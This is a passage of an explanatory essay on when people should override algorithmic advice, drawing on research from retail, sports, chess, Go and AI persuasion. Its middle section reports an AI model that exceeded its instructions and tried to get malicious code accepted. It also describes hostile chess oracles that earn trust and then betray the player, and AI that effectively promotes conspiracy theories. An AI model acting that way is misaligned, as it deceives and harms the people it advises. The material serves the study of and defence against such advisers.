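New products have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but the buyers often talk to suppliers, who know how a new part is selling through car dealers. The buyers therefore had useful information about new products that the algorithm lacked, but little more than an opinion about the old ones. A rule letting them override only on new products would have kept the gains and avoided most of the losses.

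In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele tested a different arrangement at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the sales forecast that the algorithm used to calculate what to stock. Profits were 4.92% higher than when the algorithm used its own forecast. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the improvement may not be due to the new arrangement alone. The arrangement is still attractive because the merchant supplies information the algorithm lacks and leaves the calculation to the algorithm. A football analyst could do the same by entering the backup quarterback's success rate into the model, which would recalculate the break-even chance.

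Adjusting a forecast has its own version of the override rule. Suppose the algorithm's forecast is ten units too low, and a merchant hears from a supplier that demand will be higher. Raising the forecast by ten is ideal, and anything up to 20 is an improvement. Raising it by 30 makes it 20 units too high, which is worse than leaving it alone. Over many forecasts, let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment. If the adjustments don't change the average error much, they improve accuracy only when:

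−2 × cov(ε, η) > var(η)

The left side measures how far the adjustments cancel out the algorithm's errors, and the right side measures the scatter the adjustments add. Kesavan and colleagues found that the merchants' adjustments removed about 4,130 units of variance and added 2,361, so the forecasts improved.

About two-thirds of the extra profit from the merchants' adjustments came from the tenth of products with the highest total margins, while adjustments to some low-margin products reduced profits. Yet the merchants adjusted about 80% of both the high- and low-margin established products. They would have done better to adjust low-margin products less often.

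### Checking an override before it takes effect

A company can also try to screen out bad overrides in advance. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets most prices and managers can override it. A measure the company already used predicted how each override would change the profit margin compared with the algorithm's price.

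In the first experiment, with 32,000 products, the researchers blocked only overrides that scored poorly on this measure, and profits rose. In the second, with 650,000 products, they blocked overrides regardless of score. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly, because the block also removed overrides that would have raised profits.

A chess engine could screen overrides within seconds by evaluating the player's intended move alongside its own. It could allow a move that loses a tenth of a pawn, but interrupt with a warning about one that loses a rook. But when the same program gives the advice and checks the override, its warnings will be strongest where its own evaluation is most wrong. The Go program KataGo, for example, would have rejected the moves that could have saved its ring of stones. A second program of a different design would be a better check.

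### Judging the decision and not the result

People reviewing an override usually know how it turned out, and this affects their opinion of it, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a surgeon's decision to operate. The students rated the decision higher when they read that the patient survived than when they read that he died, though the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases.

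Since 2026, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge an umpire's ball or strike call and have a machine review it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the machine upholds the call. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) compares two decisions about whether to challenge, both made in the first inning with two outs. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first strike with nobody on base. Starling Marte did not challenge a third strike that ended the inning with two teammates on base, though public tracking data put the pitch outside the strike zone.

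A count of successful challenges would credit Lowe and ignore Marte, whose decision mattered far more. *Challenge or Pass?* instead estimates how many runs the team could expect after each possible ruling, and weighs the gain from a reversal against the value of keeping the challenge. If p is the chance that the machine reverses the call, G the runs gained by a reversal and C the value of a challenge, then challenging is worthwhile when:

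p × G > (1 − p) × C

With invented values of 0.5 runs for G and 0.1 for C, a player should challenge if the chance of success is above 17%. If G is only 0.05, the chance has to be above 67%. Challenging with a 30% chance is therefore a good decision in the first case even if the challenge fails, while a 50% chance is too low to justify a challenge in the second, even if it succeeds.

To judge an override this way, a reviewer needs a record, written before the result is known, of what the person knew and believed when they made the decision. Memory is a poor substitute, because people tend to believe afterwards that their forecasts were more accurate than they were. For this reason, *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, recommends constantly calculating the accuracy of past forecasts.

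| What to record | How to record it in time | What it can show later |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's recommendation and how strongly it favoured it | Automatically | Whether the override was a close call |
| The person's choice | Automatically | How much better or worse it was than the recommendation |
| The reason | One word from a list agreed beforehand, such as "injury", "weather" or "feel" | Which reasons lead to good overrides |
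| Confidence | 60%, 75% or 90% | Whether the person is right nine times in ten when 90% sure |
| Time left | Automatically | Whether hurried overrides are worse |

A coach can say "weather, 75" into a headset in about two seconds, and an assistant can write it down. Later, a reviewer who doesn't know the result should grade both options. The reviewer should use a different tool from the original adviser, such as a second chess engine or a football model to which an analyst has added the missing fact. The reviewer should also record the size of each gain or loss, since nine small improvements may not make up for one blunder.

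The log will be most useful when it groups overrides by reason. If a coach's "injury" overrides gain two points of win probability on average and his "feel" overrides lose one, he can stop overriding on feel and continue overriding for injuries. He will need many cases of each before he can trust the difference.

### How being checked changes the mistakes

Keeping score also affects people's later decisions. The clearest evidence comes from tennis. In 2006 professional tournaments began letting players challenge officials' line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed and can overrule the official. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' original calls before and after this change, using Hawk-Eye measurements from both periods.

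Officials became more likely to call close balls "in". Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls up to 20 mm inside it. Accuracy did not clearly change across all balls within 100 mm of the line, so there was no sign that officials had grown careless knowing the machine would catch their errors.

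Under the rules, a mistaken "out" call is more awkward for officials than a mistaken "in" call. If Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the ball was out and the point is over. But an "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Almog and colleagues think officials shifted towards mistaken "in" calls because they were easier to put right. Within a match, officials who had just been overruled tended to avoid repeating that error, and they adjusted more after a mistaken "out" call.

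Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and only 109 of the 698 matches came from before the change. When the researchers compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically clear. There is some supporting evidence from baseball. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,447 challenges, of which 53.6% succeeded, and found that umpires' calls had moved towards the machine's strike zone. The league had also redefined the zone that season, which may explain part of the move. After being overruled, umpires adjusted their calls near the edge where the overruled call had been, but the effect did not consistently last into the next game.

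Public scrutiny can have a similar effect on overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed many more recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to their usual habits. Misconduct hardly changed. Judges may have been avoiding the mistake voters would notice. A released defendant who commits a crime can make the news, but nobody learns that a detained one would have stayed out of trouble.

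If a team reviews only failed overrides, its coach can avoid criticism by following every recommendation, including those he has good reason to reject. The reviewer should also grade a random sample of the recommendations the coach followed, and question him just as closely about the wrong ones. The log should include cases where the coach had a specific doubt but followed the machine anyway, because he should have overridden it in some of those cases.

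## Taking advice from a machine that may persuade or mislead

A record of past advice is useful only if the machine keeps making the same kinds of mistake. It is fair to assume this of a chess engine or a fourth-down chart, but not of an adviser with an aim other than helping its users, which can give good advice until people trust it and then make a bad recommendation when it will do the most damage.

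Suppose a player thinks an adviser is as likely to be hostile as honest. An honest adviser recommends a good move 95% of the time, and a hostile one that is waiting for its chance does so 90% of the time. After n good recommendations in a row:

odds that the adviser is hostile = starting odds × (0.90 / 0.95)ⁿ

After an adviser recommends twenty good moves in a row, the chance that it is hostile falls from 50% to about 25%. If a hostile adviser recommends good moves as often as an honest one, 95% of the time, the chance stays at 50% however long the run of good advice.

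*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a case from the institute's own testing in the summer of 2026. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A trader could face a milder version of this problem if the firm supplying the AI advice earned a commission on every trade.

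An adviser that argues its case is harder to judge under time pressure, even when it is honest. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone with 20 seconds left can inspect very few reasons, so a sound argument and a misleading one may affect the decision in the same way.

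### Chess oracles that want the player to lose

Chess is a convenient setting for studying hostile advice because engines are already far stronger than the people they would advise. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes training friendly chess advisers, or "oracles", to help a player win and hostile ones to make the player lose. The player knows how likely each kind is but not which one is giving the advice.

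They would make hostile oracles common enough that ignoring all the advice beats following all of it. Suppose a player wins half of their games alone, 95% by always following a friendly oracle, and 2% by always following a hostile one. If 40% of oracles are friendly, a player who always follows the advice wins about 39% of games. The player can gain from the oracle only by telling some of the good advice from the bad.

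Miller and colleagues expect a hostile oracle to steer the game towards positions where a losing move looks good and the damage appears several moves later. If it simply recommended terrible moves, the player would stop listening. The strategy may fail if the player notices the trap before the opponent exploits it, or if the good advice given to win trust leaves the player in such a strong position that they no longer need help.

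A friendly oracle also has trouble earning trust, because the best move can look strange to a human and a hostile oracle can offer the same reassurances. The friendly oracle may therefore have to recommend moves that are strong and also look strong.

In the plan, programs first play as the player, the two oracles, and an opponent trained without any knowledge of oracles. After millions of practice games, the researchers could see how low the chance of a friendly oracle has to be before the player ignores all advice. Ignoring advice whenever that chance is below 40% would be a worse result than ignoring it only below 20%. People could then replace the program as the player. The paper reports no games, so it explains what a hostile adviser would have to do but not how well people would cope.

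### Deception Chess

In 2023 a few amateurs tried something similar, with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* describes their first game. The player, Alex, played at the equivalent of a US rating of very roughly 800 to 900, and his three advisers were at about 1500 to 1600. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted Alex to lose. All three discussed the moves with him online for about two and a half hours.

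His opponent was a computer program, Komodo 12, whose rating the organiser guessed to be 1200 to 1300. Alex won, although if these guesses are right, a player of his strength would have an expected score of only about 0.08 without help.

The liars did Alex some harm. His first serious mistake was a pawn advance that one of them suggested on move 17, and even the honest adviser failed to see the problem with it. Four moves later, the honest adviser wanted Alex to put his queen on d5. The other liar, Aphyer, also thought this was the best move, so he argued against it, claiming that Black might trap the queen and that the suggestion was probably a plot. Alex chose a more cautious queen move. An engine later showed that Black could have trapped the queen on d5, so the worry Aphyer had invented may have saved the game.

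Near the end, the honest adviser, who was also the organiser, recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position. Everyone was suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex played something else. The organiser wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about good moves that looked suspicious.

After the game, Alex thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray him later, but Komodo played so badly that the game ended before he could. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough to sabotage Alex.

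The second game had the opposite result. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com. Max had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested. On move 22, a dishonest adviser urged him to capture a rook while his own queen was under attack. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook at once. White took his queen and checkmated him 11 moves later.

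Max said afterwards that he was sure this adviser had been lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but when the organiser told him, he correctly named the second with 90% confidence. Max still lost, whereas Alex had won despite trusting a liar. Recognising a dishonest adviser doesn't help a player much if he does it too late or can't judge the move himself.

### Why two games settle little

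The organiser thought the confusion over notation and the lack of time made the second game a worse test. Some readers disagreed, arguing that real novices also misunderstand experts and that good advisers should anticipate this. Others replied that a player who keeps mixing up the moves would lose even with three honest advisers.

Another set of games could have settled that argument. If Max had also played with three honest advisers, the difference in results would have shown how much harm the liars did, and his results with honest advisers would have shown how much the notation hurt his play. Games with no advisers would have shown whether taking any advice was worthwhile.

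The organiser ran only these two games. Even if they had been alike, one win in two would be compatible with any underlying success rate from about 1% to 99%, and they differed in the player, the opponent and the gap in skill. Both opponents were weak programs that made mistakes. The lying advisers were also amateurs who could misread a position, as Aphyer did on move 21, whereas a strong engine would hardly ever help the player by accident.

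### Whether judging a move is easier than finding one

Alex said he succeeded because he spent little effort working out who was lying and instead judged each suggested move. He found it much easier to tell whether a move improved his position than to think of the move himself. If this is true in general, a person could safely take advice from a much stronger adviser, honest or not, by checking each recommendation.

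A player who would never have found a checkmate can often confirm it in seconds once someone points it out. But showing that a move is good requires an answer to every reply, whereas a single strong reply can show that it is bad. If the opponent has 30 legal replies each time, and the adviser supplies an answer to each, the player has 30 lines to examine after one reply and 900 after two. If every recommended move is a check that leaves the opponent only two legal replies, those numbers fall to two and four. A player can therefore verify a short forcing attack, but has to take a quiet move largely on trust.

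A larger gap in skill makes this worse, because a hostile adviser can choose a trap just beyond what the player can see. In the second Deception Chess game, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general principles instead, which a liar can do as convincingly as an honest adviser.

A possible remedy is to let two advisers argue, so that an honest one can point out the flaw in a dishonest one's advice. The person then has to judge only the point on which the advisers disagree. *AI debate*, an informal test from November 2023, gave readers two positions, each with arguments from one honest and one deceptive "AI". The organiser wrote both sides' arguments.

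Three readers posted their choice for the first position, and all picked the weaker move, though it was only slightly weaker. One had a US rating of 2100, well above the level the puzzle was meant for. Another, who put himself at about 1450 on Chess.com, spent more than 20 minutes on it. He first favoured the honest side, but switched when it defended its move with a line he couldn't follow, which he took as a sign of deception. He concluded that he could not check any line three or more moves deep.

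The same reader tried the second position, where he could question both sides. After asking about several lines, he gave one side a 75% chance of being honest and played its move. That side was the deceptive one, and the move turned a position worth two pawns to White into one worth two pawns to Black. The deceptive side had supported the move with a line in which White came out ahead in material. The reader never asked the honest side about that line, and even after seeing the engine's evaluation, he couldn't see why Black stood better at the end of it.

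One reader's mistake doesn't show that debate fails. He chose his own questions, and he thought afterwards that he would have needed at least two more to catch the lie. But he had no time limit, and a coach with 30 seconds could ask perhaps one question. That question should go to the other adviser and be about the claim on which the recommendation depends.

### Arguments that change opinions

Most research on persuasive AI measures opinions, which are easier to change than to judge as right or wrong. The largest comparison with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Members of the public rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed the position in writing, then rated their agreement again. Their partners included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics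 and prepared for about eight hours.

The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI, review their own conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. After the coaching, they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

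The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

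At 240 words a minute, one of the AI's replies takes more than a minute to read, so a person with 30 seconds would see less than half of it. That limits how much the AI can persuade them, but it also leaves them no time to check what it says. The conversations in the experiment typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody has shown that the AI would keep its lead in half a minute. Even when slowed down, the AI matched the coached debaters, who had moved opinions by almost ten points.

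People may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, though an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI didn't expect to persuade it, so they argued back less, and they changed their minds more.

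In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative, and trusted AI more after talking to it.

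Covert persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion in the one long field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

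This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but less so about advisers. The covert chatbot could influence people only when the subject came up, whereas a player who consults an engine always asks about the decision itself. A hostile adviser also needs only to get one bad move accepted, which doesn't require changing anyone's opinion.

### Arguments that change decisions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured changes in both opinions and behaviour, and found sizeable effects on behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier work found the two effects can be uncorrelated, so a technique that shifts opinions may do little to change actions.

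They therefore ran a separate experiment with real money. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

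*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no effect on a similar decision. Some of the 572 participants discussed with an AI or another person how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how much they gave. The results may differ because Hackenburg's AI had instructions to raise donations, while an adviser helping someone decide need not take a side.

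A donation has no correct answer, so neither experiment shows whether persuasion leads to mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested decisions that do have correct answers. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

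None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw the neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Further analysis suggested that this didn't help because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The most extreme explanations seem to have been less convincing than the neutral ones.

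Extreme persuasion also made people much slower to decide, even though the researchers started timing only after the whole explanation had appeared. In a chess game, the clock would also run while the player read the explanation. The participants had no time limit, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done under time pressure.

These explanations were honest in the sense that they were always arguments for the AI's actual prediction. An adviser trying to mislead could choose both the answer and the reasons. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones, but it measured beliefs about misinformation, not decisions of this kind.

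### Several advisers and the pull of agreement

Consulting several advisers can protect against one that misleads. If each is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of five 84%. In practice, advisers that learned from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use such panels. In their main experiment, 260 participants each made 50 predictions about one of three subjects: people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. For each prediction, participants gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time.

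People made better decisions with advice from three AIs than from one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating, but not clearly on reoffending. Advice from five AIs helped no more than advice from three. Advice that was too mixed seems to have confused people, since a panel of five that split three to two did not improve their accuracy on any subject.

The panel's agreement mattered more than its size. The table shows what people did when their first answer differed from the majority answer of the three AIs.

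| Subject | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a split panel | Gave up a wrong answer for a unanimous panel | Gave up a wrong answer for a split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A unanimous panel made people more willing to give up both right and wrong answers, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In these disagreements, people's final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 47% to 51% when it was split. Some participants said they felt pressure to go along with the majority, though others treated it as simple arithmetic.

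When just one of the three AIs dissented, people stuck to their own correct answers much more often. This is useful if the dissenter is honest and the other two are wrong, but a hostile adviser could also dissent to make people doubt good advice. The AIs in this experiment made honest mistakes and did not coordinate.

The number of hostile advisers matters. Alex was right to treat agreement among all three of his advisers as a strong signal, because it had to include the honest adviser's opinion, though that opinion could still be wrong. A two-to-one majority would have been much weaker evidence, since two liars could form one by themselves. Five copies of the same program are little better than one, because whatever makes one misleading probably affects the rest.

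### Defences that fit the clock

A person with only seconds to decide has no time to investigate an adviser's motives, but can still limit the damage from a bad recommendation. The table shows how far researchers have tested the simplest ways to do this.

| Defence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Form an answer before seeing the advice | Tested on decisions with a clock, against flawed but honest advice |
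| Ask for a short line of play to check | Untested as a defence; informal chess trials show its limits |
| Prefer moves that leave a way back | Untested; Alex did this in one game |
| Use independent advisers | Tested on decisions without a clock, against honest mistakes |
| Keep the advice short | Tested on opinions, in conversations lasting several minutes |

Forming an answer before seeing the advice has the best support. In the alien puzzles, it reduced how much flawed advice people followed under time pressure, but they took longer on each puzzle. A chess player could save most of that extra time by settling on one candidate move before looking at the advice. Miller and colleagues suggest a stricter version to check whether a player is listening. The player commits to a move, sees the advice, and may then play only that move or one the oracle proposed.

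A player asking for a line of play should ask a narrow question, such as "What happens if they take the pawn?", because the answer can be tested on the board. A broad question like "Why is this good?" is likely to produce the kind of fluent explanation that raised reliance without raising accuracy. If the adviser's line runs past the second or third move, or depends on the opponent choosing one particular quiet reply, the player should treat the recommendation as unverified.

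In that case, it helps to choose a move that would not be disastrous if the advice turned out to be a trap. Let h be the chance that it is a trap. A bold move is better than a cautious one only if:

(1 − h) × extra gain if the advice is sound > h × extra loss if it is a trap

Suppose the bold move would raise a chess player's expected score by 0.10 if the advice is sound and lower it by 0.50 if it is a trap, while the cautious move would raise it by 0.05 or lower it by 0.10 in the same two cases. The bold move gains 0.05 more than the cautious one if the advice is sound and loses 0.40 more if it is a trap, so it is the better choice only if the chance of a trap is below about 11%. A trader can often limit the loss from bad advice in the same way, by placing a small part of an order first. A football coach has less choice, since a punt and a failed fourth-down attempt both give up the ball.

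Caution can lead a player to reject good advice from an honest adviser. Alex turned down a good pawn sacrifice because it looked suspicious, and lost nothing only because he was already winning easily. A liar who knows that a player is cautious can also invent dangers to scare him away from strong moves, as Aphyer tried to do on move 21.

Independent advisers need to differ in design, like a second chess engine that plays in another style, and should ideally be under different control. They should also answer separately, so that one cannot adapt its advice to the other's. A person in a hurry then only needs to check whether the advisers agree. If they disagree and there is no time to find out why, the person can fall back on their own first answer.

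Some protection has to be in place before the clock starts. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote false theories, and corrections afterwards reversed the change in beliefs. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching about AI also helps. Both results concern beliefs and opinions. An instruction to be accurate also protects only people who control the AI or trust whoever does.

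Shaw and Nave's timed experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing a misleading adviser under a short time limit, but their chatbot did not choose when to mislead. A proper test would give each player a few minutes, let a strong engine choose when to mislead them, and compare players who use one of these defences with players who use none.

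## Keeping the skill to disagree, and testing that it is used

A first answer is a useful defence only if the person is good at the job. Strong programs have raised human skill in chess and Go, but in some experiments people learned less when they could get the machine's answer at any time. How much people learn seems to depend largely on whether they try to find their own answer before seeing the machine's.

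### Chess computers as training partners

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained almost unobtainable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to estimate how the machines affected players' results, with data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Western players pulled ahead of Soviet players after 1977 and lost their lead after 1989, as expected if the machines helped.

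Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 points on average. That raises a player's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.52. The estimate includes people who lived where the machines were on sale but never used one, so the gain for users was probably larger.

The benefit went to players who were weaker than the best machine on sale at the time. It was also larger in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. But players with access to computers were worse at turning an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers don't have sudden lapses of concentration, so people who trained against them got less practice at exploiting such mistakes. They suggest that a training program might work better if it blundered occasionally.

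### Masters and professionals

Those early machines were mostly opponents, but later engines could also show strong players their mistakes. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) examined more than 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors. They looked for two jumps in the quality of play, one in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet reached home computers, and one in the late 2010s, when engines adopted neural networks.

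The best players' moves came closer to Stockfish's choices over the four decades, but with no period of sudden improvement. The best juniors did improve sharply around 1999. They probably benefited from engines, but the internet also gave them game databases and stronger opponents, and the study cannot separate these causes.

The top players' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, since any two things that rise over 40 years tend to correlate. The researchers left out the first ten moves of each game because players at this level know them by heart, but masters often prepare much further with an engine. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better memory of prepared moves.

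Professional Go changed much more abruptly. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Move quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in 2016 and strong programs became public the next year.

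Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) measured the change in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Before the first of these public programs came out, a professional's average move lowered the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%, and young players improved most. Professionals are not allowed to use programs during matches, so the improvement was in their own play.

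Players could have achieved this by memorising sequences the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation and found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. It rose among moves 21 to 50 too, by which time almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Memory alone cannot explain those gains. Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment that also suggests the programs were responsible. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

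However, a Go program graded the moves. If professionals had picked up KataGo's blind spots along with its habits, such as its failure to detect danger to a large ring of stones, this method would count some of their new mistakes as improvements. Such positions are so rare that they could hardly account for the overall rise, but they are where a human partner would be most useful.

### Help at the press of a button

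In these cases, players studied with the machine and then competed without it. In a 12-week chess-club experiment by Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, players who could get the machine's help on demand during practice improved by 30%, while the rest improved by 64%.

According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the platform's website, both groups played against an engine set to their level and received an alert when a position contained an important opportunity. After the player moved, the platform either confirmed that the move was best or showed and explained the one they had missed. The only difference was that one group could also press a button to see the best move before moving.

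Players with a button for AI help did better in training games and worse in later tests without it. Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that they pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. The harm came from using it in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Using it in very easy or impossibly hard positions made little difference. This breakdown by difficulty is less certain than the main result, since players chose when to press the button.

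Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, so part of the gap may be because they practised less. If learning were proportional to the number of games played, this would have reduced a 64% improvement to about 49%. That would leave most of the gap between 64% and 30% unexplained.

The players understood what was happening. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," Knowledge at Wharton reports. Strong players also overused the button, but having it set highly motivated players back less. The gap remained when the researchers retested the players weeks after the training ended. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that 40% of the group with the button would prefer no tips at all in future training. She adds that both groups improved more than club players outside the study. Those club players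 were not randomly assigned, but the comparison suggests that training was still useful even with the button.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, summarises results from slower fields, which are just as mixed.

| Setting | What the AI provided | Later performance without it |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Answers from a standard chatbot | Exam grades 17% lower |
| School mathematics | Hints from a tutoring version | No loss in exam grades |
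| Colonoscopy | Help finding growths that can become cancerous | Doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Customer support | Help answering customers | Workers still faster than before they had the AI |

The colonoscopy figures compare doctors before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed. In the mathematics experiment, the standard chatbot raised practice grades by 48% before it lowered exam grades, so a teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought it a success. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved their immediate results but harmed their later work without it, and the harm was mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. But people chose what to ask for, and those who wanted solutions may have been less interested in learning.

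### Practice and advice during play

Someone who receives advice during play is in much the same position as the players with the button. Whenever the advice arrives before they have thought for themselves, they lose a chance to practise. They also have less time to study the explanation than someone at home with an engine, and their next decision may be worse, as it was for players who had just received an action signal.

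A coach can keep using the model's advice during games and practice deciding without it at other times. Each week, an analyst could show him 20 fourth downs from other teams' games, give him 30 seconds to decide on each, as he would have on the sideline, and reveal the model's recommendation only after he has answered. Deciding before seeing the advice worked in the chess clubs, but nobody has tested it with football coaches.

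To disagree with a machine, a person needs to be right in some of the cases where it is wrong. This skill differs somewhat from playing well alone, and training with the machine may weaken it even while improving the person's play. Yao cites a 2021 study by Fügener and others in which AI advice made each person more accurate but people's answers more alike. People lost some of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked, and groups working with AI became much less effective than groups without it. None of the chess and Go studies measured whether better players had also become better at catching an engine's mistakes.

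### What thousands of chess players could not see

David Smerdon, a chess grandmaster and economist, ran a test that suggests how hard it is for a supervisor to tell from someone's decisions whether they are still thinking for themselves. The call for participants, *Can You Catch A Chess Cheater?*, offered seven real games with the moves, a graph of the engine's evaluations and the time spent on each move. People had to say whether a player had cheated with an engine.

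More than 4,000 people took the test and could use their own engines to analyse the games. Pedro Pinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that they were right about 54% of the time. That is about 3.8 games out of seven, compared with 3.5 for tossing a coin. People with more than ten years' experience reached only 58%. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven.

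Smerdon also organised an eight-player tournament in which some players secretly received engine moves at critical moments. Players could spend points to accuse an opponent, and 69% of the accusations were correct. *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* reports that the organisers sent the engine's top choice, and that each player had 20 minutes per game plus 20 seconds per move. Players were not more suspicious of opponents who had played more engine moves. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made.

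Detection may be easier with more games from the same person. But Kenneth Regan, who analysed the freestyle tournaments and also works on cheating cases, told the Los Angeles Times that proving cheating from the moves alone is "very difficult" (*A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play*, 2022).

Unlike Smerdon's participants, a supervisor can keep a record of what the machine recommended. That record shows when a trader agreed with the machine but not why. A trader who works out every order and reaches the machine's answer leaves the same record as one who clicks "accept" without reading. To tell them apart, the supervisor has to change something and see whether the trader's decisions change too.

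### Four tests of the human role

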